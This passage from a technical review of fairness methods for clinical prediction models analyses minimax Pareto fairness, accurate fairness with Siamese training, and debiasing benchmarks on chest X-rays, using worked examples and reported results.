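Switching from the prediction with the lowest mean risk to the minimax prediction lowers group 1's risk by 0.06 but raises group 0's by 0.10, so the mean risk rises from 0.48 to 0.50. The prediction is also no longer calibrated, since only 40% of the patients are ill.

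If the classifier were given each patient's group, it would predict 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for the other. The risks would be 0.32 and 0.48, lower for both groups than the minimax result. The conflict exists here only because one prediction has to serve two different groups. Lemma 4.3 shows more generally that the conflict disappears if the group can be determined from the patient data, or if patients with the same data have the same chance of disease whatever their group.

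Martinez and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute out of the model's inputs so that a hospital can use the model without knowing it. They add that a developer who has the attribute can include it as an input. Hospitals nearly always record age and sex, so leaving them out may harm both groups for little benefit.

### When no efficient model has equal risks

The minimax prediction in the table happened to equalise the two risks, but it no longer does if 40% of group 1 are ill instead of 60%. Only predictions between 0.2 and 0.4 are then efficient, because going above 0.4 moves further from both groups' true frequencies. The mean risk is lowest at 0.3, where the group risks are 0.34 and 0.50. The minimax prediction is 0.4, with risks of 0.40 and 0.48, and it requires putting essentially all the weight on group 1.

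The only shared prediction that gives both groups equal risk is 0.5, where each has a risk of 0.50. Both would be better off at 0.4. A developer who knows each patient's group could instead level down by keeping group 1's prediction at 0.4 and raising group 0's to about 0.48, which increases group 0's risk to match group 1's at 0.48. Group 0's risks under these three options follow the order in Lemma 3.2: 0.50 with the shared prediction of 0.5, 0.48 with levelling down and 0.40 with the shared prediction of 0.4.

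Equality cannot be achieved here because the disease is harder to predict at a frequency of 40% than at 20%. Even a classifier that used each group's own probabilities would leave group 1 with the higher risk. Martinez and colleagues conclude that when the lowest achievable risks differ, equality requires either unnecessary harm or better patient data. This agrees with Dutta and colleagues' finding about adding a measurement.

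### How APStar finds the weights

Nobody knows the right weights for a real dataset in advance, so Martinez and colleagues search for them with the APStar algorithm (Approximate Projection onto Star Sets).

1. Train a model with starting weights, usually equal ones. Measure each group's risk on a separate set of validation patients and note the highest.
2. Mark every group whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk found so far.
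3. Shift weight towards the marked groups.
4. Train again. If the worst-group risk has fallen, save the model.
5. Repeat from step 2, generally in smaller steps when there is no improvement, and return the best model saved.

The shift in step 3 is

μ ← (αμ + (1 − α)/(Km) × **1**) × K / ((K − 1)α + 1),

where **1** is a list with a 1 for each marked group and a 0 for the others, m is the number of marked groups, α is a setting between 0 and 1, and K is a counter that makes later shifts smaller. When a shift succeeds, the algorithm caps K so that the next one isn't too timid. The final factor keeps the weights adding up to 1.

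In the example with frequencies of 20% and 60%, equal weights give risks of 0.40 and 0.56, so APStar marks group 1. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, and K = 1, the new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The prediction becomes 0.5, the exact minimax solution, after one update. Real problems take more updates, and Martinez and colleagues allowed up to 20, each of which required retraining a network. A "plug-in" version needs less computation because it estimates each group's disease probabilities once and then applies the formula in Theorem 4.2 to any weights, which made up to 500 updates practical.

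APStar converged in their simulations, but they had no proof that it always does.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

The larger medical test used MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The task was to predict which patients would die, using statistics on the 10,000 most frequent words in the clinical notes from their first 48 hours. This is prognosis rather than diagnosis, but the same measures apply, with death in place of disease.

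Martinez and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome (survived or died). The groups ranged from older white survivors, with 56.7% of the patients, to younger non-white patients who died, with 0.4%. The researchers compared an ordinary model with the minimax one and with a balanced model, which samples the eight groups equally often during training. The last row of the table adds post-processing with Hardt and colleagues' method to equalise error rates between the age and ethnicity groups. All figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

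| Model | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, worst group | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Balanced | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax with post-processing | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The ordinary model's 89.5% accuracy is barely better than the 88.6% a model would get by predicting survival for everyone, since only 11.4% of the patients died. Of every 1,000 patients, about 114 die. The ordinary model predicts 25 of those deaths and raises 16 false alarms, while the minimax model predicts 86 and raises 210, or roughly three extra false alarms for each extra death predicted. If one missed death is as bad as nine false alarms, the illustrative weighting from the ovarian tumour example, the minimax model is clearly better, even though its accuracy is 13.3 points lower.

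Simple balancing accounts for 47.8 of the 53.6 points that the worst group gains, and for 10.1 of the 13.3 points of lost accuracy. Compared with balancing, the minimax model predicts seven or eight more deaths per 1,000 patients and adds about 40 false alarms. The worst group's further gain of 5.8 points is larger than the variation between splits, so it is probably real. Later tests on chest X-rays compare worst-group methods with balancing more systematically.

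Three earlier fairness methods did far worse, with worst-group accuracy between 25% and 32%. But the comparison is uneven, because at least two of them used only age and ethnicity to define groups, while the minimax model also used outcome.

The post-processed model illustrates Lemma 3.2. Equalising error rates cut the disparity from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but average accuracy fell in all eight groups, including from 86.0% to 72.6% for younger non-white survivors. The remaining disparity is probably mostly noise. The eight groups' average accuracies lie within a point of one another, but Martinez and colleagues compute the disparity in each split before averaging, and the smallest group's accuracy varies a lot between splits.

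#### What happened to the demographic groups

The groups were defined partly by outcome, so the only possible errors in a "worst group" of patients who died are missed deaths. To find out whether older or non-white patients are badly served, a hospital needs to combine the results for patients who survived and those who died. The table does this, with overall accuracy calculated from each demographic group's share of deaths. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first, then the minimax model's.

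| Patients | Deaths predicted | Survivals predicted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55, white | 34.6% → 81.7% | 98.8% → 84.8% | 94.7% → 84.6% |
| Under 55, non-white | 26.7% → 78.9% | 99.0% → 86.0% | 94.3% → 85.5% |
| Over 55, white | 21.2% → 75.2% | 98.1% → 74.1% | 88.3% → 74.2% |
| Over 55, non-white | 19.0% → 73.1% | 97.8% → 72.6% | 88.2% → 72.7% |

Under the minimax model, overall accuracy falls in all four demographic groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups roughly doubles, from under 7 points to about 13. Sensitivity rises by at least 47 points in every group and the gap shrinks from 15.6 points to 8.6, so the model comes closer to equal opportunity. But the gap in specificity grows from about 1 point to 13. Among patients who survive, about 26% of the older ones now get a false alarm, compared with about 15% of the younger ones.

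Whether the minimax model is fairer to older patients depends on the measure, because it misses far fewer of their deaths but wrongly predicts death for far more of those who survive.

### Skin lesions, with the diagnosis as the group

The second medical test used HAM10000, a collection of more than 10,000 magnified images of seven types of skin lesion. Moles make up 67% of the images, and dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, about 1%. Martinez and colleagues found that the ordinary model's performance did not differ significantly by age or race, so they treated each diagnosis as a group instead.

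Accuracy for the worst diagnosis rose from 2.6% with the ordinary model to 52.6% with balancing and 56.9% with the minimax method, while the disparity fell from 91.1 points to 32.5 and then 19.8. Accuracy over all images fell from 78.5% to 70.1% and then 64.7%. The minimax model beats balancing by only 4.3 points on the worst diagnosis, about as large as the variation between splits, and its overall accuracy is 5.4 points lower.

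For a dermatologist, the important change is in melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The ordinary model labelled 43.7% of melanomas correctly, the balanced model 58.1% and the minimax model 67.5%. Across the same three models, the share of moles labelled correctly fell from 93.7% to 73.5% and then 64.1%. Unless the developer changes the loss, the method treats all these mistakes alike, so labelling a melanoma as a mole counts no more than labelling a mole as another harmless growth.

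When the groups are diagnoses, minimax training also does little to improve a model's ability to detect disease. Martinez and colleagues show that the best classifier then multiplies the ordinary model's probability for each diagnosis by μ_a/p(a), the diagnosis's weight divided by its frequency, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a two-way outcome such as death, with equal weights and 11.4% of patients dying, this changes a predicted 11.4% chance of death to 50%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. The adjustment has the same effect as lowering the threshold for predicting death from 50% to 11.4%.

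The intensive-care test isn't quite this simple, since age and ethnicity also defined the groups and the network could learn new features. Still, the published comparisons for both tests leave out the natural baseline, which is the ordinary model with better thresholds. The reweighting also means that a doctor who read a prediction of 50% as an even chance of death would be badly misled. Martinez and colleagues call their models well calibrated, but they checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy within each group.

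*Minimax Pareto Fairness* also includes non-medical data, which better show the method's effect on demographic groups. In US income records grouped only by sex, the minimax method raised men's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered women's from 92.3% to 91.9%, compared with an ordinary model of the same simple type. The paper is therefore strong evidence that reweighting improves accuracy on rare classes, but much weaker evidence that it closes demographic gaps.

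### Group risk is not individual fairness

Minimax Pareto fairness addresses group fairness but not individual fairness, though descriptions of it sometimes present it as covering both. Its objectives are averages over groups, so two patients with nearly identical scans can receive very different predictions without affecting the result, as long as the group averages stay the same. Martinez and colleagues mention individual fairness only in passing, as a separate idea.

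The two kinds of fairness can conflict. In the example with frequencies of 20% and 60%, showing the classifier each patient's group lowers both group risks, but patients in different groups whose other data are identical then receive predictions of 0.2 and 0.6. This violates the condition of Dwork and colleagues unless the measure of similarity, d, counts group membership as a medically relevant difference. A developer could combine both kinds of fairness in one optimisation problem by adding an objective that penalises pairs of patients whose predictions differ by more than d allows, but somebody would still have to specify d.

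A follow-up paper, *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021), partly addresses this problem by dropping the fixed list of groups. Its method protects every group above a minimum size ρ, including groups that nobody has named. Training alternates between two algorithms. One selects the share ρ of patients with the highest losses, and the other retrains the model to reduce those losses. A further condition makes the model as good as possible for everyone else.

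The minimum size matters a great deal. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the paper proves that protecting all groups below a critical size

ρ* = 2 E[min(p, 1 − p)],

where p is a patient's chance of disease given the data, leaves only one solution: predict 50% for everybody. The expectation is the error rate of the most accurate possible classifier, so the critical size is twice that rate. If the best classifier is wrong for 10% of patients, no useful model can protect every group that makes up less than 20% of the population.

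This is because somebody choosing groups freely can match each ill patient with a healthy one who has the same data. In a group made up of these pairs, the data don't help identify who is ill, so nobody can do better than a coin toss. Making the protected groups smaller until each contains one patient can't achieve individual fairness.

In tests on MIMIC-III and three non-medical datasets, results for the smallest groups came close to random guessing, as the proof implies. On US income records, a model that protected all groups making up at least 15% of the data was right for 62% of white people and 68% of black people. Raising the minimum to 40% increased these figures to 80% and 88%. *Blind Pareto Fairness* generally performed better for everyone else than an earlier method that also protects unknown groups, when both performed equally well for the worst-off group.

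### Later algorithms

Diana and colleagues developed a different algorithm and proved that it converges, a proof APStar lacked. They treat training as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains the best model for the current group weights, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows with that group's error. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds. With K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the worst group's error within ε of the lowest possible. For eight groups and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 416 rounds.

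The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact best model every time. That assumption is realistic for linear regression, but Diana and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for classification errors, where their algorithm is only a well-motivated approximation. They also criticise APStar for relying on knowledge of the underlying distributions. This criticism seems too harsh, because the version that retrains the network needs only each group's measured risk.

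Their experiments on US reoffending data clearly show the harm that Lemma 3.2 describes. The minimax model's worst group had an error rate of about 32.5%, while a method that forced equal errors left every group at 38% to 39%.

Their relaxed version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a limit γ, is more useful for medicine. A hospital can vary γ to see how much accuracy is lost with each improvement for the worst group. The limit can also apply to missed disease alone. Pure minimax would be useless for that purpose, because a model could miss no cases simply by flagging every patient.

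A minimax criterion fixes only the highest group risk, so with several groups many different models can satisfy it. The Pareto requirement of Martinez and colleagues rules out any model whose risk for one group could be reduced without increasing another group's. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) goes further by selecting, among the models with the lowest worst-group error, those with the lowest second-worst error, and so on through the remaining groups.

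More recent work focuses on speed and other types of model. *M²FGB* (2025) applies the minimax approach to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is popular for tabular data such as blood results. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, reduce the computation needed per update when there are many objectives. Their method, which they tested only on artificial functions, looks for an efficient point where all the weighted objectives are equal. In the example with frequencies of 20% and 40%, no such point exists if both groups' risks are weighted equally, so the method's guarantee wouldn't apply to a disease that is simply harder to predict in one group.

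### Wrong labels and hard cases

Martinez and colleagues assume that the recorded diagnoses are trustworthy, and the argument about unnecessary harm can go badly wrong if they aren't. In the made-up hospital that illustrated Blum and Stangl's result, doctors missed half of group B's cases, and the model that best matched the records classified everyone in group B as healthy. If the classifier can see each patient's group, that model has the lowest recorded error in both groups, 10% in group A and 25% in group B, so it is the minimax choice.

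Requiring equal sensitivity made the model far more accurate when judged by the true diagnoses, but it raised the error measured against the recorded diagnoses, which Martinez and colleagues would count as harm. Minimax fairness does not protect a group whose illnesses doctors overlook, because the model appears to serve that group reasonably well.

The other objection applies even when every label is right. A group may be worst served because its cases are intrinsically hard, and extra weight can't change that. With frequencies of 20% and 40%, moving from the lowest mean risk to the minimax prediction lowers group 1's risk by 0.02 and raises group 0's by 0.06. Group 1 then has the lowest risk any model could give it, but it is still the worst-served group. Something similar may have happened in intensive care, where the four older groups had nearly the same Brier risk, between 0.34 and 0.35,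 and the younger groups all did better. The experiment can't show whether notes about older patients are less informative or whether a better model would have made more accurate predictions from them.

Martinez and colleagues suggest that developers limit how much one group's risk rises to reduce another's by capping the ratio between the groups' weights. That ratio determines how much one group's risk rises for each small reduction in the other's. At the minimax point in the first example, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so lowering group 1's risk by the last 0.01 raises group 0's by about 0.03. A cap of two to one would stop the search at a prediction of 0.47, with risks of 0.46 and 0.52. The data can't determine the right cap, because choosing it is a judgement about whose errors matter more, much like choosing a threshold for surgery.

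## Accurate fairness: requiring the correct answer whatever the patient's group

Minimax fairness compares averages over groups, whereas *Accurate Fairness* (Li, Wu and Su, 2022) sets a criterion for each individual patient. A classifier must give the patient the correct answer, and must still give it if the sex, age or ethnicity in the patient's record is changed. In tests on census, credit and criminal-justice data, neural networks trained this way made more consistent predictions with no loss of accuracy. The criterion has a serious problem in medicine, because the correct diagnosis can depend on a patient's sex or age.

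### The definition

Write x for a patient's ordinary data, such as symptoms and blood results, a for the sensitive attributes, and y for the true diagnosis. The patient's "similar counterparts" are records (x, a′) with the same ordinary data but different sensitive attributes. They don't have to belong to real people. A classifier f is accurately fair to the patient if, for every possible a′,

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K × d((x, a), (x, a′)),

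where D is a distance between outcomes, d is a distance between records, and K is a constant, zero or larger, that sets the leeway.

The condition also applies to the patient's own record, where a′ = a. A record is at distance zero from itself, so the prediction must equal y exactly. The prediction for a counterpart may differ from y by up to K × d. Suppose the patient is ill, so y = 1, and K × d is 0.1 for a record that differs only in sex. The patient's own score must then be 1, and the counterpart's must be at least 0.9.

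Individual fairness follows in one step. The direct distance between two predictions can't be longer than a detour through the true diagnosis, so

D(f(x, a), f(x, a′)) ≤ D(f(x, a), y) + D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ 0 + K × d((x, a), (x, a′)).

This is the condition of Dwork and colleagues, applied only to a patient and the patient's counterparts. The restriction avoids the hardest part of their definition, which is deciding how alike two patients with different blood results are. Setting K to zero also removes the need to compare sensitive attributes. Li and colleagues call this strict version accurate parity, and it requires every counterpart to receive the patient's true diagnosis. For yes-or-no predictions, the strict and general versions are identical whenever K × d is below 1, because two answers either match or differ completely.

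The restriction also narrows the protection. Two women whose blood pressure differs by a single point are not counterparts, so their predictions need not be similar. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because one of the women might be ill and the other healthy, and a rule that made their predictions more alike would then make at least one prediction less accurate.

Under accurate fairness, a prediction counts as fair only if it is correct, so a model can't become fairer by getting more patients wrong in the same way. This definition partly reconciles fairness with accuracy. But no classifier can be right about everyone when some ill and healthy patients have the same recorded features. Even a well-calibrated risk of 20% fails the criterion, because every patient is either ill or healthy and only a score of 0 or 1 can match the truth. Fairness and accuracy therefore conflict again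 when a developer has to choose which patients the model will get wrong.

### What it implies for groups

Li and colleagues also prove that accurate parity implies demographic parity and equal error rates between groups in an augmented population, where each patient appears once for every value of the sensitive attribute, always with the same diagnosis. The proof doesn't contradict the 40-patient example, in which even a perfect classifier failed demographic parity, because that population was not augmented.

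After augmentation, each group in that example contains 40 records, 12 of them for ill patients. A perfect classifier flags 30% of each group and so satisfies demographic parity on the augmented data, although it still fails that test among the real patients. The copying has made the disease equally common in both groups, which it often isn't in real populations.

The theorem also covers only patients for whom the classifier already meets the criterion. If a model misses 10 ill patients in group A and 30 in group B, the theorem excludes all 40. It therefore does not guarantee equal opportunity among all the patients a hospital sees.

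### Siamese training

Li and colleagues train a model for accurate fairness using a Siamese network, which is several copies of one network that share weights and process different inputs side by side. The procedure has six steps.

1. Take a training record and copy it once for every other value of the sensitive attributes. Leave everything else unchanged, including the diagnosis.
2. Run the original and its copies through the identical networks.
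3. For each version j, calculate the ordinary loss plus a penalty for breaking the fairness condition: L(y, f(x, a_j)) + λ_j × [D(y, f(x, a_j)) − K × d_j].
4. Raise the multiplier λ_j if version j breaks the condition. Lower it, though never below zero, if there is leeway to spare.
5. Adjust the shared weights to reduce the total over all versions.
6. Repeat for every training record until the weights settle or training reaches its time limit.

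The multipliers increase the penalty for repeated violations, so training gradually focuses on the versions the network keeps getting wrong. This encourages fairness but does not guarantee it, and the trained networks still broke the condition for some people.

The number of copies grows quickly with each added attribute. In the US census data that Li and colleagues used, sex has 2 values, race 5 and age 71. Varying all three together would produce 710 versions of each record, or about 32 million records from 45,222 people. Li and colleagues also tested a method that makes fewer copies, using only the highest and lowest values of each attribute, and it worked about as well.

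### The fairness confusion matrix

An ordinary confusion matrix counts correct and incorrect predictions for ill and healthy patients. Li and colleagues sort correct and incorrect predictions by consistency instead of illness, which gives four kinds of prediction.

| | Every counterpart gets the same prediction | Some counterpart gets a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True fair | True biased |
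| Wrong | False fair | False biased |

A true biased diagnosis might be one where the model detects a woman's heart disease but would have missed it if her record said "male". In a false fair diagnosis, the model would miss the disease whichever sex was recorded.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 diagnoses, of which 70 are true fair, 10 true biased, 15 false fair and 5 false biased. Its accuracy is 80%, and 85% of its predictions are consistent. Three further measures combine these properties:

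- Fair-precision is the share of correct predictions that are also consistent: 70 / (70 + 10) = 0.875.
- Fair-recall is the share of consistent predictions that are also correct: 70 / (70 + 15) = 0.824.
- Fair-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.875 × 0.824 / (0.875 + 0.824) = 0.848.

Fair-F1 is flawed because neither of its ratios counts false biased predictions. If the 15 false fair diagnoses became false biased, fair-recall would rise to 1 and fair-F1 to 0.933, even though the model would be no more accurate and 15 more patients would have results that depended on their group. The share of all predictions that are true fair is a safer measure because it would stay at 70%.

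None of these measures handles rare diseases well. If 10 of the 100 patients are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy makes 90 true fair predictions and 10 false fair ones, for a fair-F1 of 0.947. A hospital could avoid this misleadingly high score by filling in the matrix separately for ill and healthy patients. The true fair share among the ill would be a strict form of sensitivity, counting only the cases the model would detect whatever the patient's recorded group.

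### Results outside medicine

Li and colleagues tested their method on three standard fairness datasets: the census records, 1,000 German credit applications and 6,172 US reoffending records. They report relative accuracy gains of 8.38% to 13.69% over the average of other bias-mitigation methods, depending on the type of model. All of those other methods were less accurate than a model with no fairness treatment. For neural networks, the Siamese method reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 76.9% for the four other methods and 87.1% for the untreated network.

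The table gives the neural-network results as proportions, averaged over the three datasets and ten runs. It includes SenSeI, the most accurate of the competing methods, which penalises a network for treating records differently when only their sensitive information differs.

| Measure | Untreated | SenSeI | Siamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.871 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| True fair | 0.827 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
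| True biased | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| False fair | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| False biased | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Fair-F1 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Statistical parity difference, original data | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.111 |
| Statistical parity difference, augmented data | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

For every 1,000 people, the Siamese method added 40 true fair predictions and removed 36 true biased ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from making correct predictions consistent rather than correcting wrong ones. The 0.3-point rise in accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. Still, improving consistency without losing accuracy is an achievement, since SenSeI lost two points of accuracy to improve consistency. The Siamese networks were also the only method rated better on both accuracy and fairness under Fairea, a benchmark for judging whether a trade-off is worthwhile.

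Group fairness hardly changed among the real people in the data. The statistical parity difference, the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions, rose from 0.105 to 0.111. In the augmented data, this gap almost vanished, as it did in the 40-patient example. One of the two measures of unequal error rates rose slightly and the other fell slightly, both by less than the variation between runs.

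Among simpler models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.3% with logistic regression but fell from 82.7% to 82.1% with support vector machines. The untreated logistic regression already gave every counterpart the same prediction, so it improved only in accuracy, perhaps because the copies acted as extra training data.

Li and colleagues don't compare their method with a network that never sees the sensitive attributes. Such a network gives all counterparts the same prediction, so it makes no biased predictions by this definition. Without this comparison, we can't tell from their results whether the Siamese procedure does better than removing the sensitive attributes from the data.

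Their final test used 68,191 records from Ctrip, a large online travel company. The task was to recommend a type of room service, and the sensitive attributes were six customer habits, such as how far ahead people book. With a five-layer network, true fair predictions rose from 28.1% to 63.7% and false fair predictions rose from 7.1% to 32.1%, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.5%. A three-layer network showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 66.4% to 66.0%. Li and colleagues report that the method served 93% of customers fairly, but about a third of those customers consistently got the wrong recommendation. This may not matter much for a hotel room, but in diagnosis a false fair result is a missed disease or a false alarm that the patient would have received in any group.

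*RobustFair* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, uses the matrix to search for small changes to a record that make a model's prediction wrong, biased or both. It found 2.2 to 7.8 times as many biased cases as earlier testing methods, and retraining on the cases it found improved accurate fairness by 7.2% without reducing accuracy. The datasets again covered income, credit, banking and reoffending. The method would be harder to use in medicine, because it has to estimate the true label of each altered record, and there is no real patient to examine to check that estimate.

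### When sex or age changes the diagnosis

None of these tests used medical data, and the central assumption is weakest in medicine. Siamese training gives every copy of a patient's record the original patient's diagnosis. That is correct only if two people whose data differ only in sex, age or ethnicity have the same disease status.

Treating identical records identically can cause unfairness. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving MELD, a score for severe liver disease that relies partly on creatinine. Healthy kidneys remove this waste product from the blood, so a high level suggests kidney trouble. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, but MELD applies the same standard to both. It therefore tends to underestimate women's kidney problems, which makes women less likely to receive a liver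 transplant.

In a hypothetical example, 100 women and 100 men have the same creatinine level and no other recorded differences, but 60 of the women and 20 of the men have kidney disease. The table compares the most accurate classifier that uses sex with the most accurate one that ignores it.

| Classifier | Correct diagnoses | True fair diagnoses | Ill women found | Ill men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
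| Flags women, clears men | 140 of 200 | 0 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Clears everyone | 120 of 200 | 120 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The fairness confusion matrix strongly favours the classifier that finds nobody. Siamese training would lead to the same place. It would turn the 200 records into 400, with 40% of the "women" and 40% of the "men" labelled ill, so the most accurate answer for every record would be "healthy". In this example accurate fairness costs 10 points of accuracy, and all the patients who lose a correct diagnosis are ill women. (The 40 healthy women do gain, because they no longer get a false alarm.)

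No training method can satisfy the criterion for both an ill woman and a healthy man whose records differ only in sex. To be accurately fair to her, the classifier must flag his record, but to be accurately fair to him, it must clear the same record. More generally, a classifier can be accurately fair to two people only if their true diagnoses differ by no more than K × d. It can therefore meet the criterion for everyone only if this holds for every pair of counterparts.

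Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, object to this kind of comparison in general. They argue that changing only a patient's sex may create a "phantom" who is unlikely to exist in real life. They add that age matters in any clinical decision, and that men have a higher risk of non-small-cell lung cancer than women. But it is hard to tell whether biology fully explains such a difference or whether some unknown bias contributes, so a doctor can't dismiss concerns about bias just by calling sex relevant.

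Their example of kidney donation suggests a better approach. A calculator used in the US predicts a higher risk of transplant failure for kidneys from black donors than for those from other donors with otherwise identical data, which makes fewer of their kidneys eligible. Later research suggested that genetic factors might justify the difference. Liu and colleagues would replace ethnicity in the calculator with those factors, so that two donors with the same genetic results could reasonably receive the same prediction, whatever their ethnicity. Better measurement again reduces the conflict, as we would expect from Dutta and colleagues' third theorem.

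A developer could also build more realistic counterparts. Counterfactual fairness, a related criterion, uses the whole record a patient would have had if they had belonged to a different group. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) explain in *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare* that this means adjusting the other data to reflect the change instead of flipping a single field. The male version of a woman's record would also have a higher creatinine level, so giving it her diagnosis would make more sense. This requires a causal model of how sex affects every measurement in the record, which is far harder to produce than a copy with one field changed.

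### Where identical treatment is reasonable

The assumption is much safer for attributes with no direct bearing on the disease. Changing the insurance field in a patient's record doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. If a model's diagnosis changes when only that field does, something is probably wrong. The fairness confusion matrix would be a simple way to find such cases.

Training a model to match recorded diagnoses can even correct bias in them. In the made-up hospital from Blum and Stangl's result, a model trained this way classified everyone in group B as healthy, because doctors had missed half of that group's cases. Suppose the classifier sees only each patient's group and the result of a test that is right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. Across both groups, 1,500 patients test positive, and 1,125 of them have a recorded diagnosis.

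Siamese training copies all 1,500 patients into both groups. In each group, 75% of them are recorded as ill, so the model flags them all as ill. Its accuracy on the true diagnoses reaches 90%, the same as Blum and Stangl's fair classifier. This works because group A's records are sound and the disease looks the same in both groups. A model trained without the patient's group would reach the same accuracy.

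Accurate fairness is difficult to test on images because an X-ray has no field for sex that a developer could edit to create a counterpart. If the classifier receives only the image, changing the sex in the accompanying record has no effect, so every prediction counts as consistent. The classifier would appear free of bias even if it detected the patient's sex from the image and relied on it.

### Individual fairness in medical research

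Medical researchers seldom use individual fairness of any kind. Of the 467 papers on clinical AI fairness that Liu and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 435 (93.1%) used group fairness and 20 (4.3%) used individual fairness. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a 2026 systematic review, found that every study it included assessed group fairness. It suggests that group measures dominate because they are better established and easier to interpret, whereas individual and counterfactual measures require modelling unobservable situations.

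Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, catalogued 63 fairness metrics from 42 studies. Only two measured individual fairness, and neither used patients' actual outcomes. The 48 metrics that used outcomes all compared groups, so none of the 63 combined correctness with individual fairness as Li and colleagues propose. The count is probably a little low, because the review excluded causal measures that require counterfactual predictions. Matos and colleagues say individual metrics are scarce because they are difficult, and sometimes controversial, to put into practice. They also note that some sensitive attributes may reflect biological differences that legitimately affect health.

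Anderson and Visweswaran searched specifically for individual fairness and found 32 relevant articles from 2013 to 2024, six of them about healthcare. Two of the six are arguments about concepts or trial design, not tests of a model. Another is an interview study in which many of the 12 participants doubted that comparing individual patients made sense, and more of them preferred group fairness. The remaining three applied a method to data:

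- One adapted individual fairness to survival predictions, where researchers lose track of some patients before learning the outcome.
- One used hospital records to look for unfairness linked to social conditions in deaths within 30 days of an MRSA infection.
- One estimated the age of fetal brains from MRI scans, using similarity between cases to improve predictions for rare ages.

None of these tests whether a diagnosis stays correct when the patient's group changes.

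Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that group measures suit hospital managers and public health officials, that individual measures are closer to a doctor's decision about one patient, and that ignoring either seems unethical. But individual fairness still lacks a measure of how similar two patients are. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls this the bottleneck that has prevented wide adoption, even in personalised medicine.

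*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) proposes a looser test that could be easier to use in a clinic. The test compares each person's prediction with those for a neighbourhood of similar people, giving more weight to the most similar, and gives that person a score. A doctor could use a high score as a reason to look at a patient again. Unlike accurate fairness, the test doesn't require the prediction to be right, so a model that missed the same disease in a whole neighbourhood would pass.

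## Nine debiasing methods on chest X-rays

Fairness methods for medical images often change how the network learns. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine alternatives to ordinary training. None of the others did better than the simplest, which balances the groups in the training data. Some methods could equalise error rates between groups, but only by making the model worse for every group.

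### The benchmark

The X-rays came from two public collections. MIMIC-CXR has 376,206 images from 65,152 patients in Boston, and CheXpert has 222,792 images from 64,427 patients at Stanford. For each collection, Zhang and colleagues trained separate models to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture and "No Finding", the label for an X-ray with nothing wrong. They compared results by sex, ethnicity (White, Black or other) and age (four bands from 18 to over 80).

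| Aim | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Balancing | Samples smaller groups more often, so that all groups count equally |
| | Separate models | Trains one model for each group |
| Equal error rates | Adversarial | Trains a second network to predict the patient's group, and penalises the classifier when it succeeds |
| | MMDMatch | Penalises differences between groups in the whole distribution of scores |
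| | MeanMatch | Penalises differences between groups in the average score |
| | FairALM | Treats equal error rates as a constraint and adjusts the penalty during training |
| Better worst group | GroupDRO | Shifts weight towards groups with higher loss after each batch of images |
| | ARL | Trains a second network to put more weight on patients the classifier gets wrong |
| | JTT | Trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the first one's mistakes |

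The main results are for the No Finding label in MIMIC-CXR, which Zhang and colleagues describe as representative of the rest. A positive prediction means the model classified the X-ray as healthy, so a false positive is a missed disease.

With ordinary training, the largest gaps were between age groups, and the model ranked older patients' X-rays much less accurately. The gap between Black and White patients depended on the measure. At a single threshold, the model missed disease more often in Black patients but raised fewer false alarms, while AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly. Prevalence probably explains part of this, since the No Finding label applies to 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of White patients'. A calibrated model that reads both groups' X-rays equally well will still rate Black patients as healthier on average, which is the conflict that Kleinberg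 and colleagues proved.

No method significantly outperformed balancing on any measure. GroupDRO, the closest of the nine to the minimax methods, did not significantly improve results for the worst group. ARL and JTT produced models that were less accurate and less well calibrated. Balancing sometimes beat ordinary training and separate models for each group, especially on AUROC. The separate models probably did worse because each learns from fewer patients. For example, only 5% of CheXpert patients are Black.

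### Raising the penalty

The adversarial method, MMDMatch and MeanMatch all add a term to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × disparity penalty.

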